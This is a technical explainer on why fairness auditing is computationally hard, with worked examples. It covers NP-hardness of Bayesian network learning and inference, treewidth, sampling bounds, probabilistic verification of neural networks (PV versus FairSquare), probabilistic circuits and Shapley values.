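There are 25 possible graphs for three features and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so a program cannot score them all. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the graph with the highest score is NP-hard, even if each feature has at most two parents. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other search problems, and nobody has found one. Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed in 2004 that the problem stays NP-hard with unlimited data if features may have up to three parents.

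These results concern the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems are sometimes tractable in practice. They report that solvers for one common type of optimization problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

Most programs use a shortcut, such as the hill climbing in FVGM, which stops when no single change to the graph improves the score. Tabu search can continue past that point because it accepts the best available change even if the score falls, and it keeps a list of recent changes that it cannot undo. Neither method guarantees finding the best graph. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) uses tabu search with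 a list of ten on 14 datasets.

The search is much easier if the auditor can order the features beforehand, for example by putting age and sex before education and education before occupation. Each feature can then have only earlier features as parents, so no choice of parents can create a cycle, and the program can choose each feature's parents separately. For 20 features with at most three parents each, it has to score only 6,195 sets of parents. The order also fixes the direction of every arrow, which the data often do not determine. If the order is wrong, though, the arrows will point the wrong way, and the network may need more than three parents per feature to describe the population.

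### Why exact probabilities can be hard to calculate

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Take three yes/no features A, B and C, each "yes" with probability 0.5, and add a feature F that is "yes" exactly when

(A or B) and (not A or C).

Four of the eight combinations of A, B and C make this true, so P(F = yes) = 4/8 = 0.5. The probability is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could calculate it for a puzzle with hundreds of features could therefore also determine whether that puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

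The probability also gives the number of solutions, here 0.5 × 8 = 4. Dan Roth used this connection in 1996 to show that exact inference is as hard as counting the solutions. Computer scientists call such problems #P-hard and believe they are harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

Approximating the answer doesn't always make the calculation easier. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard even if the estimate may be off by almost 0.5. Always answering 0.5 would be nearly as accurate. Their result applies when the auditor fixes the values of some features and asks about others. When no values are fixed, random sampling gives a good estimate quickly.

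### Treewidth

Exact calculation is easy for some networks because a program can deal with one feature at a time. In the moving company's network, sex → L → C, the probability of a certificate is

P(C) = sum over L of P(C | L) × [sum over sex of P(sex) × P(L | sex)].

The inner sum removes sex and leaves a table for L alone, with 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The outer sum removes L and gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. In a chain of 20 yes/no features, the same method finds the distribution of the last feature in 19 small steps, whereas summing the joint distribution involves over a million terms.

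This method is called variable elimination. Each step multiplies the tables that contain a feature and then sums that feature out. If the feature has links to many others, the result is one large table that covers all of them. The treewidth of a network is, by convention, one less than the number of features in the largest table the program has to build when it removes the features in the best order. A chain has treewidth 1, and a feature with three parents makes the treewidth at least 3.

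For n yes/no features and treewidth w, the number of steps is roughly

n × 2^(w+1).

With 20 features, the calculation takes 320 steps for a treewidth of 3 and about 1.3 million for a treewidth of 15. If each feature had ten values, a treewidth of 15 would require tables with 10¹⁶ entries. Finding the best order for removing features is NP-hard, but simple rules, such as always removing the feature with the fewest links, often work well.

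A low treewidth makes it easy to calculate probabilities about the population, but not necessarily approval rates. To calculate an approval rate the same way, the program has to add the decision to the network as another feature, whose parents are all the features the classifier reads. A classifier that reads 20 features raises the treewidth to at least 20, even if the features form a chain.

The calculation can still be fast if the classifier has a simple form. FVGM uses the fact that a linear classifier depends only on a weighted sum, but its running time doubles with each feature in the network. If the network is a chain, storing one result for each remaining threshold and each value of the previous feature should avoid this doubling.

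### Running the audit by sampling

Drawing one person from the network takes one pass through the graph. For 20 features, the program looks up 20 rows and draws 20 random values. Downstream resampling adds at most another pass and a second query to the classifier. Treewidth doesn't matter here, because the parents' values are already set when the program uses each table.

Hoeffding's bound gives the number of people the auditor needs. To estimate an approval rate with an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, the auditor needs

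n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 people, regardless of the number of features. Halving the error requires four times as many people, and reducing it to 0.001 requires about 1.84 million.

The bound holds for any approval rate and somewhat overstates the number of people needed. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 9,600 people for a rate near 50%, and fewer for higher or lower rates.

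Estimating a parity gap requires a larger sample than estimating a single rate, because both groups' rates contain sampling error. If the auditor draws equal numbers from both groups, the same bound requires about 73,800 people per group for an error of 0.01 in the gap. Estimating a disparate impact ratio can require far more if approval is rare. For the lender that approves 2% of men and 1% of women, an error of up to 0.01 in each rate would allow a ratio anywhere from 0 to 2.

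Measuring an influence can take fewer people because the auditor compares each person's original decision with the altered one. If the resampling changes 5% of a group's decisions, about 1,900 people are enough to measure the change in the group's approval rate with an error of 0.01, using the normal approximation. With separate samples for the original and modified distributions, the auditor could need about 19,200 people in each.

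### Conditioning on a rare event

Suppose the auditor wants to know the approval rate among people with a combination of features that occurs with probability 0.01. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws people from the whole population and discards everyone without that combination. To keep 18,400 people, the program has to draw about 1.84 million. If the condition consists of 20 independent yes/no features that each match half the time, the program keeps about one person in a million.

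The extra draws don't require extra queries, since the program can discard people before submitting them to the classifier. This matters to an outside auditor, for whom a query may be much more expensive than a draw.

Conditioning on a protected attribute takes no extra computation if the attribute has no parents in the network, because the program can set it to the desired value and draw the other features from their usual tables. American Indian people make up about 1% of the Adult dataset, but an auditor whose network has no arrows into race can generate as many records for this group as needed without rejecting any samples, although the group's tables are still estimated from few real records.

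Conditional resampling redraws one feature given all the others. It cannot change the parity gap, but it is also fast, because the program needs only the feature's own table and those of its children. For a man without a certificate in the moving company example, the program compares 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for being able to lift the load with 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for being unable to. The probability that he can lift it is 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62, as before. Conditioning becomes slow when some of the other features are unknown, because the program then has to go through all their possible values.

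Likelihood weighting discards fewer people than rejection sampling. The program sets the known features to their required values, draws the rest, and gives each person a weight equal to the probability of the known values given the values of their parent features. To study certificate holders, it would draw sex and lifting ability and set the certificate to "yes". People who can lift the load get a weight of 0.6, and the others get 0. Half of the sample is then useful, compared with 30% under rejection sampling. With many conditions, however, a few people can have nearly all the weight.

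The Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown feature at a time, can be more efficient, but it can get stuck. If every man can lift the load and no woman can, a record that starts as a man who can lift will stay that way, because the sampler would have to change sex and lifting ability together.

### A faster verifier for neural networks

An auditor who wants a proof needs a different method. FairSquare reached its 15-minute limit on a neural network with only three inputs and two hidden units. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a much faster program called PV. Like FairSquare, PV divides the possible inputs into boxes, but it splits them with simple rules instead of using an SMT solver to search for good boxes.

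PV starts with a single box that contains every possible input, and knows only that the probability of interest lies between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the boxes with the highest probability under the population model.
2. Calculate limits on the neural network's output within each box.
3. If the network approves everyone in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it approves nobody, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
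4. Split each undecided box in two.

Suppose a very small neural network has one hidden unit,

h = max(0, income + fitness − 0.5),

and approves an applicant if h is at least 0.6. Both inputs run from 0 to 1. In the box where both are at most 0.5, their sum is at most 1, so h is at most 0.5 and the network refuses everyone. If this box holds 40% of a group, the group's approval rate is at most 0.6.

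In the box where income is at least 0.75 and fitness is at least 0.5, h is at least 0.75, so the network approves everyone. If 20% of the group are in this box, the approval rate is at least 0.2. Further splits narrow the range between 0.2 and 0.6.

For larger neural networks, PV calculates the limits for many boxes in parallel using CROWN, which encloses the output between two linear functions of the inputs. To verify a disparate impact ratio, PV bounds two probabilities for each group: that a person belongs to the group, and that a person belongs to the group and is approved. Like FairSquare, it stops when both bounds on the ratio are on the same side of the threshold.

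A Bayesian network fits this method well because a program can calculate the exact probability of a box from the network's tables. This calculation requires inference in the network, so a high treewidth would slow PV down throughout. Verification remains #P-hard in general, however the boxes are chosen. Boetius and colleagues leave the rounding errors of computer arithmetic for later work, so the bounds are proven only if those errors are too small to matter.

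### Results on the FairSquare problems

PV solved all 18 problems in a test that covered three small neural networks, the three population models from FairSquare, and two fairness measures. FairSquare solved 14 on the same computer. Where both succeeded, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare. The four problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes all involved the three-input network. PV took 4 and 5 seconds for the two that tested the ratio of approval rates, and 40 and 56 seconds for the two that compared only qualified people. The published version, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025), reports an overall reduction in solving time from tens of minutes to tens of seconds on several benchmarks.

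The more important result for an auditor came from changing the population. The FairSquare models produce impossible people, such as people with negative ages, so Boetius and colleagues repeated the test with every feature limited to a realistic range. These are the results for the three-input network and the ratio of approval rates.

| Population | FairSquare, original ranges | PV, original ranges | PV, realistic ranges |
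|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pass, 451 s | Pass, 2 s | Pass, 1 s |
| Network | No verdict in 900 s | Pass, 4 s | Fail, 2 s |
| Network with constraint | No verdict in 900 s | Pass, 5 s | Fail, 3 s |

The impossible inputs had been hiding a failure. This is the only one of the three neural networks that uses capital gain, and nearly half of the people in the original correlated populations have a negative capital gain. That probably explains why the verdict changed only for this classifier.

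Realistic ranges made PV faster in every case but one. The exception was the test on qualified people under the network with the constraint, which took 56 seconds before the change and reached no verdict in 15 minutes after it. The approval boundary seems to be complicated in a region that contains a larger share of the population once the unrealistic values are removed.

### How the time grows with the number of inputs

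To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a set of eight problems based on US census data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the audit compares men with women. The smallest problem uses only sex as an input, and the largest adds seven features, including age, education and weekly working hours.

The population model is one Bayesian network fitted to all eight features. The smaller problems use the same network, summed over the features the classifier does not receive, so the population stays the same as the number of inputs grows. For each problem, Boetius and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units.

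Because all the features are discrete, a program could also check every combination. There are 2 combinations with one input, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Checking them all was faster than PV for up to three inputs, and PV was faster from four on. PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but did not finish the one with eight within an hour. These times come from a four-core processor released in 2013, without a graphics card. Newer hardware should be faster, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that better hardware would probably allow only a few more inputs.

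With four inputs, PV took about as long for neural networks with up to 10,000 hidden units or ten layers as for small ones. This may not hold in general, since the larger networks were no better at the task and may have learned rules as simple as those of the small ones.

Random sampling would easily handle the eight-input problem with the same 73,800 people per group, but the auditor would give up certainty.

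PV can also stop early and report the bounds it has reached. In a test on a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, it bounded the share of inputs that broke a safety rule between 0.61% and 2.26% after one minute, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact program took 8 hours and 46 minutes on a faster computer to find the true value, 1.43%.

Later verifiers divide the inputs differently. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on whether the input to a hidden unit is positive or negative, a strategy that works well for ordinary verification. The resulting regions are not boxes, which makes their probabilities harder to calculate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses random samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, then divides the inputs with regression trees. Its tests include the aircraft networks and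 a controller for landing a rocket.

### Tree-shaped networks

Limiting every feature to at most one parent makes the calculation much easier. In 1968, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed how to find the best network of this kind quickly. Their method measures how strongly each pair of features is related and keeps the strongest links that do not form a loop. With 20 features, there are only 190 pairs to measure. The resulting network has treewidth 1, so exact probabilities are also easy to calculate.

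Restricting the network to a tree can distort an audit. In the invented population of loan applicants, age, income and education were each related to the other two, but a tree with three features can have only two links. It leaves out the weakest, between age and education, and can then represent the population as age → income → education.

This tree gives the correct gap for a lender that approves everyone with a high income, because it keeps the link between age and income. If another lender approves everyone with a degree, its true approval rates are 0.20 for applicants under 30 and 0.40 for the rest, but the tree gives 0.28 and 0.37. The estimated gap is therefore 0.09 instead of 0.20, and the estimated ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.50. Downstream resampling would also give wrong results, because redrawing income in this tree changes people's education.

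### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit stores a distribution as a network of additions and multiplications. For the moving company, the circuit is

0.5 × man × [0.8 × able × (0.6 × cert + 0.4 × no cert) + 0.2 × unable × no cert]

+ 0.5 × woman × [0.2 × able × (0.6 × cert + 0.4 × no cert) + 0.8 × unable × no cert].

To find the probability of a complete record, the program sets the terms that match the record to 1 and the others to 0. If a feature's value is unknown, the program sets all of that feature's terms to 1. For the probability of a certificate, it sets "no cert" to 0 and every other term to 1, which gives 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.3. One pass through the circuit computes any probability of this kind, and a conditional probability takes two passes.

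This works if the parts of each sum in the circuit cover the same features and the parts of each product share no features. A program can convert a Bayesian network with low treewidth into such a circuit. If the treewidth is high, the circuit may become enormous, and the conversion becomes the difficult step instead of the calculation.

An auditor can also learn a circuit directly from data, without a Bayesian network. The circuit can give fast, exact answers about a complicated population, but it doesn't show which features depend on which, so the auditor cannot tell which features to redraw in downstream resampling.

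Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, use circuits to search for discrimination patterns. These are cases where a person's predicted chance of a favourable decision changes by more than a set amount when they also disclose a sensitive feature, such as sex. Each yes/no feature can be yes, no or unknown, so 20 features allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, partial descriptions.

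Their exact search rules out large parts of this space and can prove that a circuit contains no such patterns. A faster version, which samples descriptions at random, finds many patterns but cannot prove that none exist. The number of patterns can also be a problem for the auditor. A model trained on COMPAS had 2,338 patterns with a change above 0.05. Selvam and colleagues reduced these to 38 by keeping only those that no other pattern beat on both the size of the change and the share of people affected.

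### Checking one person's protected attributes

Antonucci and colleagues study a different question. They use a Bayesian network as the classifier and ask how far a person's predicted probability could change if their private features, such as sex and race, took other values. The obvious method is to try every combination, which takes 2,048 predictions per person for 11 yes/no private features, but they found a shortcut.

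The shortcut starts from the odds of the two outcomes:

odds = P(outcome 1, features) / P(outcome 0, features).

The odds of outcome 1 against outcome 0 are a ratio of two probabilities, each a product of entries from the network's tables. Tables that do not contain the outcome contribute the same factor to the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. The odds are therefore a product of ratios, one for each table that contains the outcome. The predicted probability of outcome 0 is 1 / (1 + odds), so it is lowest where the odds are highest.

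Most probable explanation is the standard problem of finding the values that maximize a product of tables. A program can solve it with variable elimination by taking the largest value at each step instead of the sum. If no ratio contains more than one private feature, the program can choose each feature separately, so 11 yes/no features require only 22 comparisons. If many private features occur together in the same ratios, variable elimination may be no faster than trying every combination.

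The saving was small in the main tests, which had at most three private features. It grew when Antonucci and colleagues treated up to 11 features as private in a dataset on students' mathematics grades. They also found that predictions tended to be more accurate when they depended less on private features.

The shortcut needs a yes/no outcome and a complete record for each person. Antonucci and colleagues note that it does not apply to group fairness, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate a parity gap. With a smoothed network, it can also select impossible inputs, such as female husbands, because it changes only the private features.

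### Shapley values

Dividing a decision among 20 features with the Shapley value involves 2²⁰ sets of known features, and the conditional version needs a conditional probability calculation for each. In 2021, Guy Van den Broeck, Anton Lykov, Maximilian Schleich and Dan Suciu studied when a program can avoid this work. If all features are independent, calculating Shapley values is about as hard as calculating the average prediction, which is easy for a decision tree but #P-hard for logistic regression.

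The same team proved that, with correlated features, the conditional version is intractable even for a network as simple as naive Bayes, in which one feature is the parent of all the others, and even when the classifier is trivial. Such a network has treewidth 1, so each conditional probability is easy to calculate. But each set of known features requires division by a different number, so the program cannot combine the million or so calculations into a few.

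The independent version can be much easier to calculate. Reda Marzouk, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Katz and Colin de la Higuera showed in 2025 that a program can calculate it in a reasonable time for several kinds of model when the population follows a hidden Markov model, which is a chain-shaped Bayesian network with unobserved features. They also proved that it is intractable for many neural networks and tree ensembles. In a second 2025 paper, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, the same group showed that Shapley values for neural networks with two-valued weights are tractable if the layers are narrow, but remain hard to calculate if the layers are wide, even with few layers.

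An auditor can estimate the independent version by repeatedly picking a random person and changing their features to the applicant's values one at a time, in random order. Hoeffding's bound gives about 73,800 orders for an error of 0.01 for each feature with 95% confidence, or roughly 1.5 million queries for one applicant with 20 features. The conditional version also needs new conditional draws at every step.
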